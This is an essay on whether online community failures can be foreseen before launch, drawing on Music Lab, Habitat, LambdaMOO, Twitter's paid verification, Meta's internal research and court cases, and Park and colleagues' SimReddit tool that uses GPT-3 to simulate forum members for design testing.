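Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, let the same music market develop several times from the same starting point. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people, most of them young Americans, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. A random fifth of participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each world. They ran the experiment twice,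 with 7,149 and 7,192 participants, so each world had about 700 people each time.

They measured a song's success by its share of all the downloads in its world. To measure unpredictability, they compared each song's share between every possible pair of worlds and averaged the differences:

*U* = average over the 48 songs of [ average over the 28 pairs of worlds of |*m*ⱼ − *m*ₖ| ]

Here *m*ⱼ and *m*ₖ are the song's shares in worlds *j* and *k*. If each song had the same share in every world, *U* would be zero. Any two groups differ a little by chance, so Salganik and colleagues also randomly split the participants who saw no download counts in half 1,000 times and measured how much the halves differed.

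In both experiments, the worlds with download counts differed from each other more than the random halves did. The gap was larger in the second experiment, which listed songs by popularity, than in the first, which listed them in random order. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Watts gives an example in *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, an article for general readers. The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th among people who couldn't see the counts, but came first in one world and 40th in another. Even a song in the top five for quality had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five for downloads. A repeat with 2,930 participants with quite different backgrounds and tastes produced similar results.

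This is good evidence that early accidents can grow. The songs were identical in each world and the participants were alike on average, so more market research would not have revealed the winners. It is weaker evidence about online communities, because the participants could not talk to each other and had nothing to fight over. Salganik and colleagues suspect that influence is stronger outside the experiment, where people share opinions and the media promote some songs over others. But a founder or moderator can correct a bad start, which nobody did in Music Lab.

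Later experiments suggest that the way a site displays items strongly affects what people choose. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reviews several that separated the effect of seeing other people's choices from the effect of a song's place in the list, two effects that Music Lab's second experiment had combined. In one of them, position mattered twice as much as social influence. Another, held in a supervised computer laboratory, found no effect of social influence. In a mathematical model of the same kind of market, *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015), ranking songs by quality instead of popularity makes the outcome predictable, even though people can still see what others chose. If that is right, operators who rank posts by popularity make their own platforms harder to forecast. A new platform can't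 easily rank by quality instead, because it first has to find out which posts are good.

### The case for late rules

Rules written after a dispute can fit what people are arguing about. After their treasure hunt failed, Morningstar and Farmer stopped trying to steer players towards planned activities and added what players seemed to want. They report that players used almost everything they added, and that as developers they had more influence over the world than when they had tried to control it. A pre-launch ban on all violence in Habitat would have spoiled the game for about half the players in the poll. Allowing violence only in the wilderness suited more of them, but the developers did not find that compromise until players had started shooting each other.

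Members may also accept a rule more readily if they have had a say in it. According to Farmer's notes on Habitat, a shop sold magic wands that could send any avatar to another place, and thieves used them to remove people and take their belongings. Farmer limited how many times a wand would work, as he had always intended, without giving players a say. Many players were outraged, partly because some had been using the wands to rescue people who were lost.

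Two incidents in Habitat come closer to a comparison. In each, a staff member playing a villain accidentally dropped a gun that could kill with one shot, and a player picked it up. The first time, a staff member threatened to cancel the player's account unless he returned it, which upset him and his friends. The second time, Farmer stayed in character and bought the gun back for 10,000 tokens at a public exchange, and everyone was pleased. But the second player also got 10,000 tokens, so the friendlier method may not fully explain the better reaction.

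Present-day communities also rely on members when changing rules. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2025), a study based on 40 interviews with leaders of subreddits, fan wikis and independently run social media servers, found that growth or decline often prompted rule changes, and that change depended on whether members had a way to give feedback. But leaders adopted some rules to make their community look legitimate to outsiders, so a rule added later does not always come from a dispute among members. Wikipedia and r/AskHistorians, a subreddit where historians answer questions, both have places for members to discuss how the community should work. *Beyond the Individual* (2025), a study of how researchers should treat online communities, reports that only a small percentage of members become interested in such questions. The members who help make the rules may therefore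 be a small and unusual group.

None of this shows that members accept a rule because they helped to write it. Neither Habitat nor LambdaMOO tried the same rule with and without a vote. Leibmann and colleagues found that members' opinion of how a subreddit is run improves for a time after moderators add a rule, but they suggest the simpler explanation that any new rule shows the moderators are paying attention. They also found better results for rules that tell people what to do than for rules that tell them what not to do, so a rule's wording may matter as well as who wrote it.

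Self-government can also fail. Shirky recalled that LambdaMOO's wizards eventually took their powers back, saying that the place had been falling apart without them. He also described a vote on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, over whether to create a group about Tibetan culture. Anyone on Usenet could vote, and the proposal failed largely because Chinese students who would never have used the group opposed it, arguing that Tibet was part of China. Shirky concluded that a community's committed members sometimes need more say than everyone else, which is hard to reconcile with letting users as a whole decide.

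Waiting also means that some people get hurt before anyone learns which rules are needed. In Habitat that usually meant losing some tokens. In LambdaMOO, one of Mr. Bungle's victims told Dibbell that she had been in tears as she wrote her complaint. She had not agreed to help the community learn that it needed a voting system, and the new one came too late for her.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The same difficulty arises with new technologies of every sort. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. He wrote that controlling a technology is difficult, and quite often impossible, because people know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify controlling it in its early stages, when they still could. Once the consequences are apparent, "control has become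 costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time people understood the pollution, they depended on cars.

Collingridge's dilemma only partly supports waiting. Ignorance at the start is a reason not to write detailed rules then, but the difficulty of changing things later is a reason not to leave everything until after launch. Collingridge himself preferred decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and where finding and fixing it costs little. A platform's written rules often meet that test. OpenAI, for example, changed its approach to cartoon characters in Sora within days. Design can be harder to undo once people and businesses rely on it. Venmo, for example, kept its public feed through years of complaints.

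Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, pointed out a weakness in this answer. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, because somebody has to watch for errors and be ready to fix them. An operator can't decide how much to spend on that without knowing roughly how frequent and serious the errors will be, and Collingridge had ruled out this kind of forecast. Croy thought Collingridge had exaggerated the ignorance, since few technologies are wholly new. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, also suggest that experience with similar decisions can help people avoid big mistakes, even when they know little about the particular technology.

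Designers of a new social network can look at decades of forums, chat rooms and games. Their position is much more like that of electric car designers in 1990 than that of car designers in 1908, who had much less experience to draw on.

### Events and kinds of event

The main objection to waiting is that events of a given kind may be predictable even when a particular event is not. A fire insurer does not know whose house will burn down next year but has a good idea of how many will. In Music Lab, nobody could have named the winning song in a given world, but in both experiments success was more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. A forecaster who knew this could have said beforehand that showing download counts would make the hits bigger.

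The trouble at LambdaMOO was also familiar. One user said she had experienced virtual rape "many times over" before the meeting about Mr. Bungle. Users already had a command for hiding another person's words, and the wizards could delete accounts, as administrators could in nearly all worlds of this type. Before they gave up settling disputes, the wizards could have expected that someone would do something similar and decided who would deal with it, even though nobody could have known that Mr. Bungle would attack those two people that night.

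Although Shirky had doubts about planning, he was frustrated that people kept making the same discovery. His earliest example was Communitree, a Californian message board of the 1970s founded on open access and free speech. Boys at a high school got hold of modems and filled the board with obscenities. The founders either could not keep them out or could not bring themselves to censor them, and they shut the board down. Shirky found the 1990 account of Habitat very similar to Communitree's story. He said the best way to learn is to have someone tell you, "Don't go in that swamp."

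Farmer has since written such a warning himself, in a 2022 post listing what online games with trading typically need, including a way to report problems, someone to judge disputes, and the power to reverse a trade or destroy an object. He quoted Ian Schreiber, who had worked on an early online card game and recalled that the vast majority of customer support emails were requests to undo a trade because of a scam. A designer who read this would expect fraud in a new game with trading, but would not know which trick players would use.

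An operator who expects harassment, fraud and spam can write a general rule against each before launch, set up a way to report them, and give somebody the authority to act. These steps would probably have spared LambdaMOO three days of argument over whether anyone could punish Mr. Bungle, but they would not have stopped him from coming back under another name. On Reddit, too, enforcing rules seems to be harder than writing them. Van Koevering and colleagues found that moderators there keep revising their rules about enforcement.

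An operator can also expect a kind of event without knowing how members will feel about it. Habitat's developers knew that players would shoot each other, since they had supplied the guns, but they did not know that half the players would want it to stop.

The objection can also become empty if the kinds are broad enough. "Some users will misbehave" is true of every platform but doesn't help anyone design one. A useful forecast is specific enough for a designer to act on, and Habitat's developers had one. Before they started, QuantumLink, the online service that hosted Habitat, warned them that players might alter their copies of the software to cheat, as some of its customers already did. The developers therefore decided that the central computer should never trust data from a player's computer. They made exceptions for a few features where this saved work and they thought cheating would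 do little harm, and players altered their software to cheat in exactly those features.

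## The view that failures are foreseen and launches go ahead anyway

Habitat's developers knew that players might cheat and still left ways to do it, because closing them meant more work. Some critics think most platform failures happen this way. Their evidence is that the same problems appear on one platform after another, and that in several well-documented cases employees described a failure in writing before it happened.

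### Masnick's learning curve

Six days after Elon Musk bought Twitter, Masnick (2022), in *Hey Elon*, offered him a "speed run" through the lessons of content moderation, borrowing a gaming term for finishing as fast as possible. Masnick edits Techdirt, a site about technology policy. He wrote that new social networks typically declare themselves the platform for free speech, discover some basic problems and then make hurried changes. He set the essay out in levels, like a game. In each one the owner announces a policy and an employee arrives with bad news. The sequence goes roughly like this:

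1. Anything goes, until someone posts images of child sexual abuse.
2. The owner bans those images, and copyright holders start demanding the removal of their work.
3. The owner agrees to that too, but some users take free speech to include slurs and harassment. Other users leave and advertisers stop buying.
4. The owner restricts abuse, and further exceptions follow, some of them because countries have their own laws about speech.

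In 2009 Twitter banned only spam, impersonation and copyright violations, according to the legal scholar Danielle Citron and the computer scientist Hany Farid, whom the blog The Illusion of More quotes. Twitter's only safety employee then asked Citron for a memo about threats and stalking.

In a passage that Gruber (2022) quoted, Masnick wrote that the order and seriousness of the levels can change, but that basically every major platform ends up in the same place. The second claim is a little too strong, since Truth Social, for example, still has no specific rule on hate speech. Platforms may also look similar partly because those that never learned the lessons no longer exist. Masnick more or less allows for both points in Techdirt's *Elon Discovers When Content Moderation Makes Sense*, where he says that rules can vary a lot and that some "free speech" platforms did not learn quickly enough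 to survive.

Masnick's essay is good evidence that many failures are foreseeable, but it doesn't show that anyone foresaw them. Its imaginary owner is surprised at every level. In a later Techdirt article, *Elon Lost The Spam Wars To 'Pussy In Bio' Spam*, Masnick blamed people who assume they can do better than their predecessors without any of their experience. A warning might correct that overconfidence, but an owner who knows the risk and prefers to take it needs a different incentive.

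Some failures can be foreseen without knowledge of the past. In April 2024 X (formerly Twitter) began displaying "twitter.com" in links as "x.com". A link to netflitwitter.com therefore looked like a link to netflix.com and could have been used to steal passwords. Users registered several such addresses to keep fraudsters from getting them. Techdirt argued that a good trust and safety team, the staff who deal with abuse, would have caught the problem before release. As with the mispriced vending machines in Habitat, someone could have found it by checking, without a theory of how crowds behave.

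### Paid verification at Twitter

Twitter's sale of verification badges is the best-documented case of a warning before a launch. Before November 2022, a blue check on a Twitter account meant the company had confirmed the account was active, notable and authentic. Musk wanted to include the badge in Twitter Blue, a paid subscription. Techdirt reported that on 30 October managers told the staff working on it to launch by 7 November or lose their jobs. The planned price was then $19.99 a month.

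By 1 November Twitter's trust and safety team was circulating a seven-page list of risks and recommendations. Platformer's *Elon only trusts Elon* is the main source for what it contained and who saw it. The team gave its highest rating, P0, to the risks that scammers might pay for a badge because it would also give their posts more reach, and that people might impersonate world leaders, advertisers and election officials. The old badge had helped staff enforce the ban on impersonation, so selling badges would make impersonation more likely and harder to police.

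The team presented the list to Esther Crawford, a director of product management. According to Platformer's unnamed sources, Musk and his lawyer, Alex Spiro, were also briefed. Crawford seemed sympathetic but declined any suggestion that would delay the launch. When the list went round, Musk was considering charging $99 a year. He eventually charged $8 a month, which is about the same rate, but a prankster could now get a badge for about a twelfth of the upfront price.

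Twitter opened the subscription on 9 November to iPhone users in five countries. It restricted name changes on verified accounts to limit impersonation, according to a company notice quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Within two days, "verified" accounts were still posing as Tesla, Lockheed Martin and the drug company Eli Lilly. The fake Eli Lilly account announced that insulin was free, and Twitter took six hours to remove the post. Twitter stopped new subscriptions on the evening of 10 November, and Eli Lilly paused its advertising the next day.

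| Risk on the team's list | What happened by 11 November |
|---|---|
| People will impersonate leaders, companies and officials | They did, within hours |
| Scammers will pay for badges to gain reach | The best-known fakes were hoaxes |
| Well-known users will leave if they lose their badges | Untested, since they still had them |
| Staff have no automatic way to remove about 400,000 old badges | Untested, for the same reason |

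The team was right about the danger that mattered most that week. It had also won one safeguard, an "Official" label for some prominent accounts, but Musk withdrew it within hours of it appearing on launch day. Yoel Roth, who led the team until he resigned on 10 November, later said the launch "went exactly off the rails in the way that we anticipated", according to Engadget's *Twitter's former head of safety says platform is less safe*. Roth had an interest in defending his team's advice, but the list supports his claim.

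Crawford did not answer Platformer's request for comment. Musk responded by requiring parody accounts to identify themselves as parodies. On launch day he had tweeted that Twitter would do "lots of dumb things" in the coming months, keeping what worked and changing what did not. This resembles the argument that rules have to follow use, but it is a weak defence here because the company already knew what could go wrong. It needed only about a month to add two obvious protections. When Twitter reopened the subscription on 12 December, it required a confirmed phone number and took the badge away from anyone who changed their name until staff had reviewed the account.

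### What Meta's research found, and when

In January 2018 Facebook changed its feed ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. The new formula gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment, so posts that started arguments did well. In April 2019, Facebook staff recorded complaints from European political parties that the change rewarded negative posts. One party in Poland estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%. Facebook's internal research on the effects of the change became public in September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal reported on documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager.

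That was 15 months after the launch, so the research does not show that Facebook foresaw the problem. Managers learned of it from use, as defenders of late rules would expect, and the evidence that they were unwilling to fix it comes from what they did next. Staff proposed removing the extra weight for posts likely to be widely reshared. Facebook did this for health and political posts in 2020, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to go further if that meant a material loss of interactions. The company answered that the ranking change had not caused society's divisions, many of which were decades older than Facebook, and that any ranking method can be exploited.

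Haugen's documents also included Instagram's research on teenagers. One 2019 slide said that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls, but the figure came only from girls who already felt bad about their bodies, 32% of whom said Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook objected to the slide's wording and pointed out that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The survey also recorded the girls' own opinions of the cause, which cannot establish what Instagram did to them. Even without proof of cause, the research was a warning, and Facebook had it two years before the public did.

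American courts have since considered what Meta knew. In Los Angeles, a woman identified as K.G.M. sued Meta and YouTube over harm to her mental health, saying she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers showed jurors internal documents in which Zuckerberg and other executives described efforts to attract and keep children and teenagers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Such documents are better evidence of motive than of knowledge that the product was harmful. The companies replied that their services could not be blamed for complex mental health problems.

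The jury decided for K.G.M. on 25 March 2026. The third question on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) asked whether Meta knew, or should reasonably have known, that Instagram was dangerous, or likely to be, when minors used it in a foreseeable way. Jurors answered yes, but that does not show whether Meta knew of the danger or only should have known. The damages are a little more informative. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, so jurors must have thought Meta did something worse than overlook a risk. Good Morning America (2026) reported that two of the 12 jurors sided with the companies on every question about negligence and warnings. Meta appealed in July.

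A New Mexico jury had gone further the day before, finding that Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health and hid what it knew about how adults sexually exploited them on its services, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The jury counted 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law, at $5,000 each, totaling $375 million. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) says that Meta told the public its platforms were safe for children despite repeated warnings from its own employees and outside experts. This is the winning side's account, though the jury accepted much of it. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treating young people. *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (Ortutay and Yu, 2026) reports that Meta said it would appeal, and that it had been open about how hard it is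 to find and remove bad actors and harmful content.

Later cases have added less to the public record. At the end of August Meta settled with 47 states for up to $17 billion, ending a federal trial in which Zuckerberg was due to testify, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). In October it settled with another young plaintiff in Los Angeles during jury selection. A settlement can change a company's behaviour, but it means no jury decides who knew what.

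### Why a company might launch anyway

A company can usually count new users and revenue within days of a launch, and managers set targets for both. Harm takes longer to appear and is harder to measure. Facebook did not hear from the Polish party for over a year, and the Los Angeles jury was considering events that began when K.G.M. was a child. Much of the harm also falls on people outside the company. Competition also discourages waiting. Meta opened Threads a few days after Twitter limited how many posts people could read, and 100 million people signed up within five days. Perhaps as many would have joined a month later, but no manager would have wanted to risk the delay.

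A simple calculation shows why a perfect forecast might not help. Let *g* be what the company gains by launching now instead of waiting to fix a problem, *h* the expected harm that waiting would prevent, and *s* the share of that harm the company will end up paying for. Ignoring any benefit users get from having the feature sooner, waiting is better for everyone taken together when *h* is larger than *g*. The company looking after itself waits only when *s* × *h* is larger than *g*. It therefore launches when it should wait whenever

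*s* × *h* < *g* < *h*

Suppose a month's delay costs the company $1 million and would remove a 20% chance of $20 million in harm. The expected harm is $4 million, so waiting is better overall. If the company expects to pay for a tenth of the harm, its own expected loss is $400,000, so it launches. Waiting would make financial sense for the company only if it expected to pay for more than a quarter.

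The real penalties vary a lot by this measure. Meta made about $60 billion in profit in 2025, so the $942 million in New Mexico comes to less than six days' profit. The settlement with the states could come to more than three months' profit, but it came years after the design decisions it concerned, so someone choosing a feature in 2018 is unlikely to have planned for it.

People who work in moderation describe a similar pattern of spending. Participants in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that companies underinvest in prevention, and that many put attention and money into governing their platforms only after a problem arises. One said that most moderation happens "far too late". Although the participants' work would get more money if companies agreed with them, they have also seen the companies' budgets.

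Twitter's paid verification doesn't fit this calculation well, though. Much of the harm fell on Twitter itself, which depended on advertisers and lost some of them within days. At $8 a month, it took 125,000 monthly subscriptions to replace every $1 million of lost advertising, even before Apple took its commission. A careful and entirely selfish owner would probably have waited. Musk's deadline and his confidence in his own judgement seem to explain the launch better than any profit from harming others, so he more closely resembles the owner in Masnick's essay.

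### Warnings that came true and warnings that did not

Knowing how something turned out makes earlier warnings look clearer than they were. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those he also told how the war had supposedly ended rated that ending as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Jurors deciding whether Meta should have known about a danger are in the same position, because they already know about the harm the plaintiff alleges.

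Collections of warnings are also as lopsided as collections of scandals, because journalists and lawyers look for the memo that predicted a disaster and have little reason to look for memos that predicted disasters that never happened. Suppose, using invented figures, that a large company makes 1,000 changes to its product in a year and its staff object to 200 of them.

| | Caused serious harm | Caused no serious harm | Total |
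|---|---|---|---|
| Staff warned | 16 | 184 | 200 |
| No warning | 4 | 796 | 800 |

A reporter who investigates the 20 harmful changes will find that staff had warned about 16 of them, or 80%, and may conclude that managers ignore obvious dangers. A manager who remembers all 200 warnings will know that 92% came to nothing. Both figures are correct, but neither is enough to decide whether managers should have listened. Changes that drew warnings were 16 times as likely to cause harm as the rest (8% against 0.5%). If managers delayed every change that drew a warning, and each delay prevented the harm, they would delay 200 changes to prevent harm from 16. That would be worthwhile, even though most of the warnings were wrong, if a harmful change did more than 12.5 times as much damage as a delay.

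Warnings that did not come true are hard to find, but there are some. Before Twitter launched Birdwatch, which let volunteers add notes to misleading tweets, its experts told managers that conspiracy theorists could easily exploit it. The Washington Post's *Twitter can’t afford to be one of the world’s most influential websites* (2022), drawing on a whistleblower's complaint, describes a near miss in which staff discovered, the night before the 2021 launch, that they had accepted a supporter of the QAnon conspiracy theory into the programme. Twitter kept the programme, which became Community Notes, and Meta adopted a similar system in 2025. If managers had cancelled Birdwatch because of the warning, they would have lost something that a competitor later thought worth copying. Checking the volunteers more carefully would have addressed the warning with much less loss.

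Managers also act on some warnings, but those cases attract less notice. Roth, who by then had little reason to flatter Musk, told Poynter (2023) that Musk readily understood the risk of election violence in Brazil in 2022 and did not want Twitter to cause any.

To measure how often companies ignore good advice, researchers would need a dated record of every warning staff gave before a launch, including those managers accepted. Each entry would have to include what the staff member expected to happen, how likely it was and by when, since "this could be abused" is true of almost anything. The record would also need to include launches nobody objected to, and people who did not know the outcomes would have to judge which warnings were specific enough to act on. Even then, a warning that prevented a harm would look like a false alarm. Researchers could partly solve this by comparing warnings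 that managers followed with similar ones they rejected, ideally for reasons unrelated to the size of the risk, such as a fixed launch date.

No platform has published such a record. The public has only the material that Haugen copied, Twitter's staff leaked and lawyers obtained, all selected by people who were trying to show that something was wrong. It is enough to establish that some companies went ahead after a specific warning, but not that companies usually do.

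Founders of small communities, such as subreddits, rarely have a record to hide. They have no research department to overrule and generally no investors waiting for growth, and Park and colleagues' interviews suggest that they often struggle to picture what could go wrong. Bluesky is an intermediate case. In February 2024 it had twenty or fewer people working on support and moderation for nearly 5 million users, or at best one for every 250,000, according to Fortune (2024). These people were about half of its staff, however, so the company was hardly neglecting the work. After the American election that November, its user base grew by nearly 300% in about six weeks. The arrival of so many users, followed by bots and other bad actors, had probably caught the small team unprepared, according to SFist (2024). Even so, Bluesky's managers, like Digg's team, would not have been surprised that bots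 were coming.

Larger companies have a reason not to keep thorough records of risks, because a jury may later see a written warning. If managers discourage staff from writing down their worries, or cancel research that might produce bad news, a plaintiff has less to find. The Los Angeles verdict form reduces that advantage, since it allowed jurors to find against Meta for a danger it had never studied but should have known about.

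## The proposal to fill a platform with simulated users before launch

The founders of small communities usually have nobody to warn them about problems before launch. *Social simulacra* suits these founders because it lets them fill a planned community with simulated members, as Park and colleagues do.

The technique works partly because much of the text that language models learn from records people behaving badly. Developers usually treat a model's tendency to write abuse as a fault, but here it is useful, because a designer who has seen only polite conversations may not prepare for rude ones. Joon Sung Park and colleagues used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in June 2020. OpenAI had not yet trained it to follow instructions, so getting it to produce a forum took some ingenuity. Park, who led the project, later called the result "very janky" in *Simulating Humans at Scale*, an interview on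 the podcast of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital.

### How SimReddit works

SimReddit is a tool that applies the technique to planning a subreddit. The designer writes a goal for the community, any rules, and about ten personas. The tool then works as follows:

1. GPT-3 receives the ten personas as a list and continues the list until it has 1,000. Given birdwatchers and hikers, it adds campers and anglers.
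2. To create a post, the program picks a persona and puts together a prompt, the text that GPT-3 has to continue. One prompt, for a group about psychotherapy, described a student called Layla Li whose comments do not encourage suicide, attack therapy, troll or advertise. It went on to say that Layla had posted a headline to the forum, and ended with an opening web-page tag that repeated the topic and some of the rules.
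3. GPT-3 writes the headline. When it produces the matching closing tag, the program treats the post as finished, because the model would otherwise keep writing.
4. To decide on replies, the program gives each post a probability, averaging 0.65, and makes a random draw. If the draw succeeds, it adds a reply and draws again. It stops at around eight replies so that the designer doesn't have too much to read.
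5. Half the time the reply comes from a new persona. Otherwise it comes from someone already in the conversation, but not from whoever spoke last. GPT-3 sees the rules, the speaker's persona and the conversation so far.

If the probability were exactly 0.65 for every post, 35% of posts would get no reply. The average number of replies would be 0.65 + 0.65² + … + 0.65⁸, or about 1.8. Most conversations in the simulated community are therefore very short, even though it has a thousand potential members.

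A function called WhatIf lets the designer change one conversation at a time. The designer selects a comment and specifies who should reply, such as "a troll", or writes a moderator's message, and GPT-3 continues the conversation. In one example, a beginner asks how to get better at drawing, and a troll replies that anyone who can't learn from a how-to book isn't meant to be an artist. When the designer adds a gentle reprimand, the troll apologises in one continuation and dares the moderator to throw him out in another.

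Like red teaming, WhatIf lets a designer study rare harms by requesting a simulated troll instead of waiting for a real one to appear. The ordinary posts that SimReddit generates can also include abuses that the designer did not think of.

The other function, Multiverse, runs the same plan again to get different conversations. It slightly raises the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random the output is. This is similar to Music Lab's eight worlds. Park and colleagues imagine a designer who plans a hockey forum with no rules. In the first run, the conversation is civil. In the second, some members argue bitterly over which team deserves the Stanley Cup and others complain about sport in general. A designer who stopped after one run would have concluded that the forum needed no rules.

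SimReddit probably makes rules look more effective than they are, because it writes them into the description of each simulated member. With no rules, a persona described as "a bully and a troll" called impressionist painters melancholic idiots. Under the rule "be kind", the same persona said he did not much like the impressionists but could see why others might. Park and colleagues regard the rules as nudges, and some simulated members still break them, but a real bully may not read the rules at all.

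The conversations also don't affect each other. SimReddit has no votes or feed ranking, and a member who gets insulted in one thread does not remember it in the next. The tool can show a wide range of posts, but not a feud that builds over weeks or a complaint that spreads because people keep sharing it.

### One community, from first draft to final run

Park and colleagues show how a designer might use the tool through an imaginary founder called Sam. She wants a subreddit where people writing papers for UIST, an academic conference on user interfaces, can encourage each other before the deadline. Her first draft has the goal "a place for UIST warriors", a few personas such as a PhD student rushing to finish, and no rules.

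The first run surprises Sam because many posts are about where the conference will be and how to get there. She decides that her goal was too vague and rewrites it to say that members support each other as they finish their papers. In the next run the posts stay on topic, but one member cheerfully announces having finished three papers and a troll sneers at somebody who is struggling. Sam adds rules asking members to be kind and not to announce that they have submitted. In the last run the community looks much as she had hoped, apart from a few remaining trolls. She concludes that rules will never stop a determined troll and that she will have to moderate.

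Sam's change to the goal was a clear improvement. Her original wording was vague whether or not real members would have posted about travel, and it was easy to fix. The rule against announcing a finished paper is more doubtful, because real authors might enjoy congratulating each other. The simulation could show only that somebody might post such news, and Sam judged for herself that it would discourage the others.

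She also can't be sure that her changes caused the improvement, since two runs of the same plan can differ as much as the two hockey forums did. She would have to run each version several times and check whether the versions differed more from each other than repeat runs of the same version did, much as Salganik and colleagues compared their worlds with random halves. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) describes a later tool that handles this problem more directly by simulating a conversation, then replaying it with moderation added and everything else kept the same.

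### Whether people could spot the simulation

Park and colleagues first tested whether the conversations were believable. They chose 50 subreddits created on or after GPT-3's release date, so that the model could not repeat what it had read there. SimReddit generated conversations for each subreddit from its published goal and rules. The researchers recruited 200 people online and randomly divided them into four groups of 50. Participants looked through up to about 20 real posts from a subreddit, then saw one real and one synthetic conversation and tried to pick the real one. Each participant did this twice per subreddit, making 100 choices in total. The groups differed only in where the synthetic conversations came from.

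| Source of the synthetic conversations | Wrong choices |
|---|---|
| SimReddit | 41% |
| SimReddit without personas | 34% |
| Paid human writers | 32% |
| SimReddit without the goal and rules | 21% |

Somebody guessing at random would be wrong half the time. The designer's description of the community mattered most, since removing it halved the error rate. The personas helped less.

Park and colleagues describe a 41% error rate as nearly chance, which is a bit generous. Participants were right 59% of the time, so they could often, though not reliably, tell which conversation was real. With 50 people in the group, that average is uncertain by only about three percentage points either way. The simulation's better result than the human writers also means less than it seems to. According to the paper, 50 paid writers spent about ten minutes each, and ten different people contributed to each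 of the 50 communities. If those figures are right, a typical writer had about a minute per community.

The test also had participants judge one conversation at a time, using text-only threads cut off after five replies. The results show that individual exchanges sounded plausible, but not that the simulation had a realistic mix of them. A simulated community with ten times too many trolls could do well on the test if each troll was convincing, yet a founder deciding how many moderators to recruit needs to know roughly how many trolls to expect. Later researchers have set stricter tests of realism, partly because newer models have learned to be polite and tend to agree, as *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) points out.

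GPT-3 also had no information about events after its training. When the researchers asked it what COVID-19 was, it generated the answer that it was an amendment to the constitution of Brazil. For a subreddit about COVID vaccines, the description gave enough clues for the model to treat COVID as a disease, and one simulated member talked another out of vaccination. The description of a subreddit about long COVID gave fewer clues, and the model generated a confusing post about heart valves. Anyone planning a community around something new could have the same problem.

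### Whether it helped designers

The second evaluation involved the 16 designers whose interviews are described earlier. Each had drafted a subreddit they wished existed. They read SimReddit's version of it for 5 to 10 minutes while thinking aloud, then revised their draft. While SimReddit generated a new version, they saw how a troll might answer a post they had written and tried out a moderator's response. They then read the new version.

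All 16 participants found something they had not expected, and 15 revised their designs. Some surprises were pleasant, as when a participant who had planned a list of events in Pittsburgh found simulated members looking for friends to go with. Another, planning a forum on international affairs, saw a post about Russian troops in Ukraine and realised that the moderators would have to watch for organised trolling. A third, who wanted to discuss professional matches in the video game Counter-Strike, read three insults from a troll and decided to forbid members from calling players "noobs" or washed up. Participants also identified harassment aimed at women and minorities. One man planning a forum about exploring abandoned places noticed that taunts about being afraid to go somewhere dangerous could easily become misogynistic.

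WhatIf helped some designers plan moderation. In a machine learning forum, a simulated troll told a beginner that nobody would take him seriously. The designer wrote a warning to the troll and got three possible replies. She would have let the troll stay if he apologized, banned him temporarily if he insisted that he was only telling the truth, and banned him permanently if he called the community a joke. She thought she could share this plan with other moderators.

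These examples suggest that the tool mostly reminds designers of things they already know. Fifteen of the 16 were not surprised to see a troll answer their post, and Park and colleagues think the conversations work by prompting people to remember what they have seen elsewhere. That can still be valuable, since a founder who knows that trolls exist may not have thought about how to deal with them. But a simpler reminder, such as a checklist, might work as well. Park and colleagues suggest that simulated conversations may help people remember more than a checklist would, but they did not test this by giving any designers a checklist.

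The count of 15 revisions is also weak evidence because the researchers asked participants to revise their drafts, and most people asked to do that after rereading a draft for ten minutes will change something. Ten participants were largely pleased with how the conversations changed after their revisions, but the program that had suggested the revisions also produced those conversations. It puts the new rules into every prompt, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

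Nobody launched the revised subreddits and compared them with unrevised ones, so the study cannot show that a simulation leads to a better community. A trial would be feasible on Reddit, where anyone can start a community for free. Researchers could give the tool to a random half of a group of founders and count the serious incidents in each subreddit over the following year. If 30% of new communities normally have a serious incident in that year and the tool cuts this to 15%, the trial would need roughly 120 communities in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

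### The limits its inventors set

Park and colleagues offered SimReddit as a prototype rather than a forecast. Like a paper sketch of a screen, it is useful if it gives the designer ideas. They wrote that the technique will never predict how a particular community will turn out, however powerful the underlying model becomes. Their participants seem to have understood this. One doubted that the tool could predict the effect of changing a rule, "just because humans are so unpredictable".

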